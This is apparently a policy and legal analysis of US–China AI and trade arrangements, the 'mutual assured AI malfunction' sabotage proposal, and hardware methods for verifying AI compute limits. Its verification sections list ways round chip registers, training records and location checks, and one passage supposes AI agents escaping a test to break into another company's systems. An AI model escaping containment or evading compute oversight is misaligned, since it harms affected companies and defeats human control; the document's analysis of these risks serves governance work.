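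Keohane also distinguished specific reciprocity, an exchange of equivalent favours, from diffuse reciprocity, in which states contribute without keeping count because they trust others to contribute over time. The truce relies almost entirely on specific reciprocity, since nearly every concession has a counterpart and a date. Washington and Beijing now have a joint Board of Trade, the sort of body Keohane thought could help, but it held its first meeting only three days before the chip rule appeared.

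The legal scholar Andrew Guzman, in *How International Law Works* (2008), adds reputation and retaliation to reciprocity. A state that breaks its word has to offer more to get its next promise from another state. The two governments' dealings show some sign of this. Guo asked how they could discuss a broader deal if they couldn't deliver a tariff cut on $30 billion of goods. The effect is probably weak with other countries, because Washington never publicly promised to stop adding chip controls, and outsiders can't judge whether it broke a tacit understanding.

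Guzman treats retaliation as a penalty that also harms the state imposing it. The state accepts that harm so that others will believe its next threat. China's mineral controls worked this way in 2025, when they helped make Washington back down. But they become less effective the more China uses them. The Straits Times reported that on 17 November 2026, while China was protesting against the chip rule, Trump was in Manila promoting deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on "any single foreign supplier" of critical minerals. A new cut-off would give those countries a stronger reason to pay for mines and refineries outside China.

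Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner, who are more sceptical about international law, argue in *The Limits of International Law* (2005) that much apparent compliance is a coincidence of interests, in which each state does what it would have done anyway. The January licensing change fits that description. BIS justified it on the grounds of American leadership in AI and did not present it as a concession to China. Chinese exporters likewise earn money from gallium whatever Washington does.

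The affiliates rule doesn't fit. In September 2025 BIS wrote that national security required this rule or a stricter one, but six weeks later it suspended the rule without claiming that the danger had passed. Washington gave up something it wanted in order to get something else. This matches another of Goldsmith and Posner's categories, cooperation between two states that expect to deal with each other again, which describes the core of the truce better than any of the rival theories. It also implies that the truce will last only as long as the interests behind it.

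In *Outcasting* (2011), Oona Hathaway and Scott Shapiro argue that law can work without police because a community can enforce its rules by shutting out those who break them. Medieval Icelanders did this with outlaws, and WTO members do it when they withdraw trade benefits. The US and Chinese governments both use exclusion against companies, the US through the BIS Entity List and China by putting American organisations on a list of its own.

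Exclusion works less well between the United States and China. Each is too important a customer and supplier for the other to shut out without hurting itself, and no wider group of countries has joined in. There is also no agreed rule for the exclusion to enforce. WTO members normally authorise retaliation only after a panel has found a breach, whereas China alone judged the November rule, in a dispute to which it was a party.

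### A norm or only a bargain?

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. In its account, activists and governments first argue for a standard, then more and more states adopt it, and eventually most follow it automatically. A state that has accepted a norm tends to keep it even when breaking it would be advantageous, and to offer excuses when it does break it.

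There is a little evidence of such an expectation here. Washington described the November rule as closing a loophole, which it would hardly have needed to do if nobody expected it to refrain from new restrictions. China accused the United States of going back on what the leaders had agreed. But both were arguing about the terms of a deal, and neither government has said that it is wrong for a state to control foreign-made goods because of who owns the buyer or where the materials came from. Although China condemns long-arm jurisdiction, it keeps Notice 61 in reserve.

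The truce is therefore a bargain, though parts of it have held up well. For a year, neither government revived the affiliates rule, the October controls or the gallium ban, even while each accused the other of breaking different promises. Those parts are self-enforcing in the model's sense. The wider understanding about new technology restrictions has held up much less well.

The bargain may even have strengthened the claims it suspended. Before October 2025, only the United States had a detailed system for controlling foreign-made goods based on their contents, the technology behind them and the ownership of the buyer. China now has its own version, and agreeing to a suspension does not commit either government to a view on whether either system is lawful. The magnet maker in Germany benefits from the pause, but neither the company nor Germany is a party to it, and neither could object if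 Washington and Beijing let the pause lapse on 10 January.

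## Sabotage as enforcement: the mutual assured AI malfunction proposal

Washington and Beijing keep their truce by threatening to withhold goods. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a harsher threat, to disable the AI projects of any rival state that comes close to dominating the technology. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Schmidt used to run Google; and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call the standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

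### From spying to missiles

The three authors are concerned with superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly every mental task. A state that alone had such AI might develop weapons that overpowered its rivals, perhaps even their nuclear forces. If it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Either way, its rivals would have a strong reason to stop the project early, and they could increase the pressure in steps:

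1. **Espionage:** Spies find out how far the project has got.
2. **Covert sabotage:** Agents or hackers secretly spoil the work, for example by degrading a training run.
3. **Open cyberattack:** The state disrupts data centres and lets the rival know why.
4. **Physical attack:** It destroys data centres or their power supply.
5. **Wider hostilities:** It threatens or attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

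Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next. MAIM relies on acting first, unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation after an attack. It therefore matters little whether the victim can prove who carried out the sabotage, as *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) points out in reply to critics.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think that this standoff is already emerging, because AI projects are easy to spy on and their data centres are large and exposed. But they don't expect it to be stable on its own, so they want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack and how they would escalate, to build data centres far from cities, and to let rivals see enough of what happens inside them. States would also avoid protecting their projects so heavily that only a major attack could stop them. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement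 would hold for some years, until states could agree on limits and verify them.

Predicting that states will behave this way is different from advising them to. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates the probability of the prediction, assuming the United States is in the lead. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, a 60 per cent chance that it would then use attacks to delay American development by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that Washington would then back down. Multiplied together, these give about 25 per cent. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but they show how a prediction can be unlikely overall even when each step is likely.

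### When a cyber operation breaches sovereignty

Under the Lotus judgment, a state may not exercise its power in any form on another state's territory without permission. Agents who entered a foreign data centre and smashed the servers would plainly break that rule. Governments disagree about whether hackers who sabotage the servers remotely from their own country also break it.

The best-known attempt at an answer is the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which a group of international lawyers wrote in 2017 at the invitation of CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The manual is not binding, but governments often cite it. Rule 4 forbids cyber operations that violate another state's sovereignty. The Dutch government endorses the rule in a letter on the Cyber Policy Portal and names two kinds of violation: infringing a state's territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over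 its government's functions.

A commercial AI laboratory performs few government functions, so the first kind matters more. The manual's experts agreed that causing physical damage qualifies, and mostly agreed that disabling equipment so that it needs repair does too. They could not agree on milder effects, such as a spoiled training run, which can waste months of work without damaging any chips.

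Britain denies that Rule 4 is law. Its attorney general said in 2018 that there is "no such rule as a matter of current international law", in a speech quoted by CCDCOE. On this view, sovereignty is a principle behind other rules, and a cyber operation is unlawful only if it breaks one of those rules, such as the ban on intervention. France, by contrast, treats "any unauthorised penetration" of its systems by a state as a breach, according to CCDCOE.

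| Operation against a foreign AI project | British view | Tallinn Manual 2.0 | French view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying weights over a network | No breach of sovereignty | Not unlawful in itself | Breach of sovereignty |
| Spoiling a training run without damaging chips | Unlawful only if coercive | Experts divided | Breach of sovereignty |
| Destroying chips by cyber means | Probably a use of force | Breach of sovereignty, probably a use of force | Breach of sovereignty, probably a use of force |
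| Missile strike | Use of force | Use of force | Use of force |

The European Society of International Law (ESIL) notes that most states that have taken a public position accept that sovereignty applies in cyberspace. Lahmann's *On the Politics and Ideologies of the Sovereignty Discourse in Cyberspace* places the United States and its "Five Eyes" intelligence partners on one side, and China, Russia and Iran on another. The first group isn't united, since Canada has endorsed the manual's test and American officials have said that some operations short of intervention could still be unlawful. Under Britain's own position, if China secretly spoiled a training run in London, the British government would have to show coercion before it could call the operation illegal.

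### Coercion, force and self-defence

In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, the law professors Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could lawfully corrupt the data that China uses to train AI. They conclude that carefully designed operations might be lawful, because such operations would fall short of force and might not coerce China. But they discuss only the rules on force and intervention, and Corn, a former legal adviser to US Cyber Command, has long doubted that sovereignty is a separate rule. France holds that it is, so a French lawyer would reject their conclusion.

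Sabotage under the MAIM proposal is harder to defend legally than the secret operations Corn and Jensen had in mind, because it comes with a demand. Each state is free to decide whether to develop AI. A government that damages a project and threatens worse damage unless the work stops is trying to change that decision, which comes close to the coercion that the Nicaragua judgment forbids. Clear warnings would make deterrence safer, but they would also make it easier to prove that the sabotage was unlawful.

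The same difficulty arises with force, since the UN Charter bans threatening force as well as using it. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be unlawful, the threat of it is unlawful too. A published list of steps that ends in missile strikes is therefore lawful only if the strikes would be, and they would need either the Security Council's approval or a justification of self-defence.

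Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a bid for total dominance could count as an act of war, and that critics who call sabotage coercive mistake self-defence for aggression. But the UN Charter allows self-defence if an armed attack occurs, and many states extend this to an imminent attack. Corn and Jensen think it extremely unlikely that China's AI development would qualify as either. When Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, every member of the Security Council, including the United States, voted to condemn it, and a reactor is closer to a weapon than a training run is. Western governments were much less critical of the American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, so this limit on self-defence may be weakening.

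### Countermeasures need a prior wrong

A state whose rights another state has violated may respond with an act that would otherwise be unlawful, to make the wrongdoer comply. Lawyers call this a countermeasure. The International Law Commission set out the main limits in 2001:

- The other state must have broken an international obligation first.
- The injured state must normally ask it to comply and offer to negotiate, though it can act at once if its rights are in urgent danger.
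- The response must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible.
- It must not involve force or the threat of force.
- It must stop once the other state complies.

Britain disputes part of the second limit because advance notice might ruin a covert cyber operation. The first limit is the main obstacle to justifying sabotage of an AI project. No general rule of international law forbids a state from training a powerful model, so the training alone gives a rival no wrongful act to respond to. If China had first wrecked an American training run, the United States might lawfully disable some Chinese servers for a time, but doing so would be unlawful if it had blamed China by mistake.

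A state could also plead necessity, which can excuse a breach if it is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. The plea might apply to an AI about to escape human control. But other governments would probably not agree that the danger was imminent until it was too late, and lawyers generally think necessity doesn't excuse force.

A treaty that limited training would change the legal position, because a state that exceeded the limit would be breaking an obligation. The law would therefore support some sabotage once the treaty existed, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat of sabotage to bring the treaty about.

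### Stealing the weights

No treaty bans peacetime espionage as such, and most governments that can spy do so. The Tallinn Manual concludes that cyber espionage is not unlawful in itself, though the method may be. Copying a weights file over a network does not damage anything or involve any demands.

*Cyber Espionage and Public International Law* (2024) argues that a cyber operation can violate a state's sovereignty without causing harm. Outside cyberspace, a violation of sovereignty has never required harm, and the article finds no sign in states' official positions that they have relaxed this rule for cyber operations. It relies partly on a 2024 African Union statement that rejects any minimum level of harm. The argument is logically strong, but states' conduct counts against it. Governments that catch foreign spies usually prosecute or expel them and seldom accuse the other state of breaking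 international law.

Someone who steals model weights can still go to prison under national law. In 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial advantage. The promise isn't legally binding, and a government that took weights for its armed forces could say that the promise didn't cover the theft.

Theft may make a physical attack less likely. Delaney notes that if the second-placed country can steal weights late in the race, the leader may never gain a decisive lead, though the thief would still need enough chips to use them. He also lists weaker protection against the most capable state hackers among the policies that would suit a supporter of MAIM, because rivals who could see more of a project and disrupt it by cyberattack would be less likely to resort to missiles. Weakening protection would conflict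 with the EU's AI Act, and a laboratory that leaves itself open to Chinese intelligence can't be sure of keeping criminals out.

### Red lines and visibility

A deterrent threat needs a line that the rival can recognise. Hendrycks has suggested drawing it at "a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research", which could improve AI faster than people can. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a Californian institute that wants to prevent superintelligence altogether, objects that this leaves the response very late. Laboratories also automate their research gradually, so there may be no clear moment when they cross the line.

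Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can work. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and no rival has tested how bad the attack would have to be. They also expect automated research to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. The first reply has some force, but a foreign government may not know that a laboratory has automated its research, whereas everyone can see that a power grid has failed.

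Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes two ways the United States could misjudge China's AI progress. It might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud service and attack a harmless project. Or it might count chips and miss a better algorithm, much as DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Spying to prevent such mistakes could also cause alarm, because a spy who can measure a rival's progress can also steal its technology.

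Inspections would help, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the threat of sabotage gives states leverage to demand them. MIRI calls this circular, since a state must be able to detect a breach before it can credibly threaten to punish one. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a public promise to attack gives each government one more reason to assume the worst about its rivals.

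### What an attack would achieve

An attacker can destroy chips, but the developer can resume training from a saved copy of the weights. MIRI therefore expects sabotage to cause delay. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a determined state could put data centres underground or spread training over many sites.

*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI* models strikes on computing power and estimates how long the delay might be. Destroying even 90 per cent of a country's AI chips has surprisingly little effect if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a country has 1 million chips and plans to have 3 million a year later. A strike leaves it with 100,000, but if the other 2 million arrive on schedule, it ends the year with 2.1 million, or 70 per cent of what it had planned.

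Attacks on chip factories cause longer delays if they come early, before the target country has installed most of the chips it needs, but at that stage there is little evidence of danger. No attack in the last year before superintelligence caused a delay of more than three years in any of the scenarios. The attacker would have to hit several dozen sites, and the victim could recover much of the loss by giving its remaining chips to one laboratory. China would find this harder than the United States would, because it would have to hit more targets and would destroy factories whose chips it also uses.

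Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage would be useful even if it only caused delay, because it would push the rival towards less risky methods and force it to spend money on protection. If the rival continued anyway, other states would know its intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that data centres are too big and give off too much heat to hide easily underground, and that hardening them would slow a project.

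Escalation may be the strongest reason to doubt the proposal. A 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other without nuclear weapons, so the threat isn't credible. If AI projects become resistant to hackers and saboteurs, only the threat of missiles remains, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

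### Stuxnet and the Gulf

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, is the best-known case of one state secretly sabotaging another's strategic technology. It damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, but neither has ever admitted responsibility. MIRI cites an estimate that the worm affected only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges within its reach, and Iran went on enriching uranium. Many lawyers consider Stuxnet a use of force, but no state has formally said so, according to Corn and Jensen. Iran's silence on this made it easier for the attackers to avoid a legal argument.

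The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and before dawn the next day Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Amazon confirmed that drones had "directly struck" both sites and that another had landed near a third site, in Bahrain, and damaged it, according to Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026). It is unclear whether Iran was aiming at the Bahraini site. *Clouds of war* (2026), from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, calls the strikes the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres.

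Abuwasel (2026) reports in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes* that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in Amazon's Emirati network. Amazon separates the zones so that one can take over if another fails. Banking and payment services went down, and the Emirati sites were still not working normally eleven days later. SMEX, a digital rights group in Beirut, says that later Iranian attacks caused more damage in Bahrain, and that American and Israeli forces reportedly struck at least two data centres in Tehran.

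Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said the data centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Iranian state television gave a weaker justification, saying the aim was "to identify the role of these centres" in such work. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that an attacker has to establish a data centre's role before striking it. In war, a data centre is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it brings a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must treat it as civilian.

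No public evidence shows whether any army used these sites. Vincent Boulanin, a researcher on military AI, told Euronews in *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026) that they were very likely purely civilian, which would make the attack unlawful. The Just Security analysis is more cautious, but notes that the US military normally has to keep its cloud data on American territory or its own bases. The United States holds that if an army uses part of such a building, the whole building becomes a lawful target and the attacker need not weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside. That view would make it easier for an enemy to justify destroying an American data centre that runs both military and commercial AI.

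Iran was fighting a war and did not say that it wanted to slow anyone's AI development, so the strikes are not an example of MAIM. They do show that cheap drones can put large data centres out of action for weeks, and that much of the harm falls on bank customers. As Wildeford and Delaney predicted, the strikes also led to dispersal, and Emirati officials now plan to spread most of their AI campus over several sites. A Chinese attack on OpenAI's cluster there would violate the territory of the UAE, which has not made a bid for AI dominance.

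### Enforcing one norm by breaking another

Hendrycks and Khoja expect that once governments understand the danger, states will come to accept attacks on a rival's bid for superintelligence as self-preservation. States would then be enforcing a norm against seeking dominance by violating the norm against interfering with each other. Even apart from this conflict, the new norm would be hard to sustain, because AI projects are difficult to observe and a state that expects to gain permanent dominance has little reason to worry about the later consequences of breaking it.

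Secret sabotage might do less harm to the law than an open policy of sabotage. Some states have backed rebels abroad without claiming a right to do so, and nobody defended Stuxnet as lawful. These acts left the rules much as they were, though less respected. A government that announced a right to disable foreign AI projects would be asking others to accept an exception to the rules, which other states could then use too. China might use it against a laboratory in California, and China or the United States might use it against a smaller state that could not retaliate.

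Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, and that both make their systems more resilient. For missile strikes, the promise would mostly repeat the UN Charter. It would add more for cyber operations that Britain considers lawful and France does not, because the United States and China could rule them out without first agreeing on whether they are lawful. Like any other rule, the promise would be weakest when one side believed it was about to lose everything.

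Espionage is the step in the proposal that is easiest to reconcile with non-interference. In the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check the other's compliance, and not to deliberately hide things from them. Each accepted being watched because neither could otherwise have trusted the limits. But if a state's rival threatens to bomb whatever it finds, the state has good reason to refuse such terms and hide its chips.

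## The 2026 US–China understandings on AI and how they could be checked

In 2026, the leaders of the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks of AI and to set up a channel for incidents. American officials say the leaders also agreed on "joint guardrails" and on keeping humans involved in major military decisions. The two countries have not agreed to let each other monitor their AI projects, and none of the 2026 commitments is known to limit chips, training runs or model weights. Such a limit would need checks, some of which exist today while others are years away.

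### A channel for incidents

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Xiao's *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) notes that the two countries had held no official talks on the subject since May 2024.

During Xi's state visit to Washington in September, the two governments formally established the dialogue and added a communication channel for AI incidents. Each government published its own text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The texts match almost word for word, with two differences. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", because Trump thinks "artificial" makes it sound fake, while China's State Council calls it AI. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the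 US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but did not adopt it. The texts also differ on the date of the next exchange, which the White House promised "by November 2026" and the State Council "in November 2026".

Both texts presumably cover today's models, because the White House uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general. The difference in names could still cause trouble later. If the term were read in its usual sense, there would be nothing to report through the channel yet.

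InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that neither government has said when the communication channel for AI incidents will open, which incidents it covers or what each side must tell the other. An American company's AI agents might, for example, escape from a test and break into a Chinese company's systems. The texts don't specify whether Washington would have to warn Beijing before anyone in China noticed, or whether it would have to name the developer.

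Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, conclude from earlier arrangements that such talks last when the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit. One of their models is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which the two armed forces discuss safety at sea. But China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022, after the Speaker of the US House visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. A channel for AI incidents could also be suspended when the two governments most need it.

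### Guardrails and military decisions

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips abroad. Back at the White House the next day, Trump said they had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". He did not say what these would be or when the two governments would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

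Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the military understanding in a television interview the same day. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first version would cover a warship's automatic gun firing at an incoming missile, and the second probably would not. Bessent also did not define involvement, so the term covers both an officer who studies each target and one who approves a list of 500 in a minute.

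China's account is more general. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi proposed that the two countries coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. His proposal did not mention weapons. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that the Chinese readout also recorded a pledge of greater cooperation on AI, and that Washington had not yet published its own account.

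| Understanding | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on AI risks (September) | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
| Channel for incidents (September) | White House fact sheet | State Council text |
| "Joint guardrails" (November) | Trump's spoken remarks | Readout with a general pledge to cooperate on AI |
| Humans in major military decisions (November) | Bessent's interview | Xi's call to keep AI under human control |

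The September understandings therefore rest on matching written texts, and the November ones mostly on what two American officials said. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, found late in November that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work. Compliance would be very hard to check, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software update can turn the first into the second.

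The chip restrictions continue. Bessent said in the same interview that remote access to chips "has been curtailed". Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

### Britain's Manchester Compact

Britain wants a wider agreement. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

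The G20's declarations don't bind its members, and it decides by consensus, so Washington or Beijing could block the compact or weaken it. Trump is the more obvious obstacle, because on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The G20 also leaves out Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, where American and Chinese companies use a lot of computing power. Britain would have to bring them in separately for the independent checks to cover data centres.

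### What a limit would need

The two governments could go much further and promise not to train any model with more than 10^27 operations, ten times the threshold in the repealed US control on weights. A run of that size would take 100,000 H100 chips nearly ten months at 40 per cent of peak speed, and the servers would draw about 125 megawatts. Each government would have a fair chance of spotting the other's site and asking about it before the run ended. As with the truce on chips and minerals, each would have little reason to comply if it could not detect the other's cheating.

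The limit would also have to count chips in third countries, or a Chinese company could avoid it by using chips in Johor, Malaysia. Inspectors would then need permission from Malaysia, which would not be a party to the deal. The two governments would also have to settle in advance what happens after a breach. For example, they might let the injured side exceed the limit by the same amount, which would not require a judge's ruling.

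Even if everyone kept to the limit, it would gradually become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites research finding that fine-tuning a model typically takes less than 1 per cent of the computation used to train it. One per cent of 10^27 operations would take the same 100,000 chips only about three days. Developers also keep finding ways to reach a given ability with less computation, so the governments would have to lower the limit from time to time.

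A promise not to interfere with each other's AI across borders raises different problems. If a government switches off a hosted model, foreign users notice within minutes. But if it secretly sabotages a training run, the developer may blame its own engineers. Counting chips would not help detect such sabotage, but the incident channel might, if each side had to answer questions about a suspicious failure and share technical evidence. The two governments would also have to agree on whether export controls count as interference, and the United States would be very unlikely to sign a text that outlawed its November chip rule.

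### What works now

Ansari, a computer scientist at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 hardware-related methods of controlling AI computing power and rated how close each is to use. Ansari based the ratings on published research, so they may miss secret work by chip companies or intelligence agencies. The table gives the ratings for five of these methods and the main ways to get around each method.

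| Method | Readiness | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Near-term | Secret production, false records |
| Location check by signal delay | Near-term in software, needs research for tamper-resistant hardware | Stealing a chip's key |
| Inspection of data centres | Usable now | Undeclared sites, activity between visits |
| Records of training runs | Needs research | Unmonitored chips, splitting a run |
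| Remote disabling | Needs research | Physical attacks on the chip |

A chip register would resemble the accounts inspectors keep of nuclear material. The factory would give each chip an identity that is hard to copy, and every owner would report when the chip is sold, moved or scrapped. Inspectors would then compare the entries with the chips they find. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a register could start with them. It would miss the chips already in use unless their owners declared them, and smugglers would try to pass off working chips as scrapped. Customs data can already expose some suspicious trade routes.

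Inspectors can visit a declared data centre, count the servers and compare the power bill with the declared number of chips. Satellites and infrared cameras can be used to search for undeclared sites. But power use alone does not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software that analyses more detailed signals, such as network traffic and chip activity, has recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work.

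Training records would show what the chips had done. In a scheme by the researcher Yonadav Shavit, which Ansari describes, firmware on the chip saves a snapshot of the model's weights from time to time and computes a short fingerprint of each. The developer later hands over a record of the training, and inspectors check it against the fingerprints from a sample of chips. They can also rerun a stretch of the training from one snapshot to see whether it produces the next. Because the weights and data are secret, they would do this on neutral computers that both sides trust. No one has yet shown that the method is secure and efficient enough for the largest models.

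A developer could evade such records by training on chips outside the scheme or by dividing the work among several cloud companies. According to one analysis that Ansari cites, the training of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory pass as 58 separate jobs of 10^22 operations each. Training over ordinary internet connections has produced models of up to 10 billion parameters, far fewer than Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, but the technique is improving.

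With remote disabling, a chip needs a signed digital licence to keep working. Each calculation uses part of an allowance, and when it runs out the chip stops or, in one design, slows to 1 per cent of its normal speed. A state with a good laboratory could probably defeat this on a single chip by altering its circuits, but doing so on thousands would be far too expensive. Ansari therefore worries more about a state planting a flaw at the factory that weakens a whole production run. Since no chip can resist every attack, the practical aim is for tampering to leave traces that inspectors can find.

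Ansari finds that the methods most needed for a treaty are the least developed. Chip-based controls would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. If work began in 2027, they would be in wide use between about 2032 and 2035, when China may already make enough advanced chips of its own to ignore any feature that American designers add. This delay matters less for a limit on very large sites, because inspection and power readings are ready now, and Ansari rates both as well suited to a treaty.

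### Locating a chip by its delay

A location check relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose an exporter wants to know whether a chip is really in Johor, as its owner says. A trusted server in nearby Singapore can test this:

1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that no other chip has, and sends it back.
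3. The server checks the signature and stops the clock at 4 milliseconds.
4. Light could travel 1,200 kilometres in that time, so the chip can be no more than half that distance away.

*maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2 = 300 × 4 ÷ 2 = 600 km*

If a signal takes at most two milliseconds to travel from a chip to a server in Singapore, the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server, because nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Signals in optical fibre cover only about 200 kilometres per millisecond, which would put the chip within 400 kilometres. A careful inspector would still use the higher figure, because a cheat might relay the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre. China's Hainan island is more than 1,900 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip is not in mainland China.

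A long delay proves much less about the chip's location. At 20 milliseconds the maximum distance is 3,000 kilometres, a range that includes both Johor and Shenzhen. The delay may be long because the chip has moved or because the network is busy. The chip also needs time to sign the number, and the server can safely subtract that time only if the chip is known to be unable to sign faster. Measurements from servers in other cities would narrow the area where the chip could be.

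The owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip in Shenzhen can't pass as one in Johor unless someone extracts its key and installs it in a device there. Ansari cites an estimate that the software version would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years. But the check doesn't show who is using the chip. A server in Johor passes whether its tenant is a Japanese carmaker or an AI company from Shanghai, so the method would help against smuggling but do little to enforce the November rule on rentals.

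### Who controls the chip?

A country that imports chips has good reason to object if they send information to another government, and more reason if that government can turn them off. China raised this concern on 31 July 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors, and the regulator published no evidence of any.

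The lawmakers had introduced the bipartisan Chip Security Act in May 2025. The bill would require location checks on export-controlled chips within 180 days of becoming law. It would not require an off switch, but it would have officials study further security features, and Beijing could reasonably wonder what those would be. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had since developed location software that data centres can choose to install.

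The legal position may depend on how a chip is switched off. If a chip in Shanghai stops because the United States has not renewed its licence, the United States can say that it has only stopped supplying something, which is generally lawful under the Nicaragua judgment. If an American official sends a command that shuts the chip down, the act is closer to remote sabotage, and Britain and France disagree about whether that is lawful. The distinction is unlikely to reassure China, because the owner loses the use of the chip either way.

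Supporters of built-in controls reply that both countries could design and run them together. Some researchers propose requiring approval from all, or most, of an agreed group of governments for certain operations, and publishing the security processor's design so that anyone can examine it. Under such a scheme, China would have agreed to the control, and China and the United States would have equal power over each other's chips. That answers much of the legal objection, because a state can consent to foreign checks on its territory, as the UAE has done.

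The proposal does not answer the practical objection. Nobody has built a prototype of shared approval, and Ansari rates the idea as speculative. Publishing a chip's design also doesn't prove that the factory followed it, so each government would have to take apart samples of the other's chips. And if every government had to agree before a chip could be disabled, a government that had broken the limit could protect itself by refusing to agree.

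Inspections and registers are easier to accept because they don't let a foreign government shut down the computers. Similarly, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, inspects with the host's consent and cannot shut down a reactor remotely. The United States might still be more reluctant than China, because it has more large data centres and would have to open more of them to Chinese inspectors.
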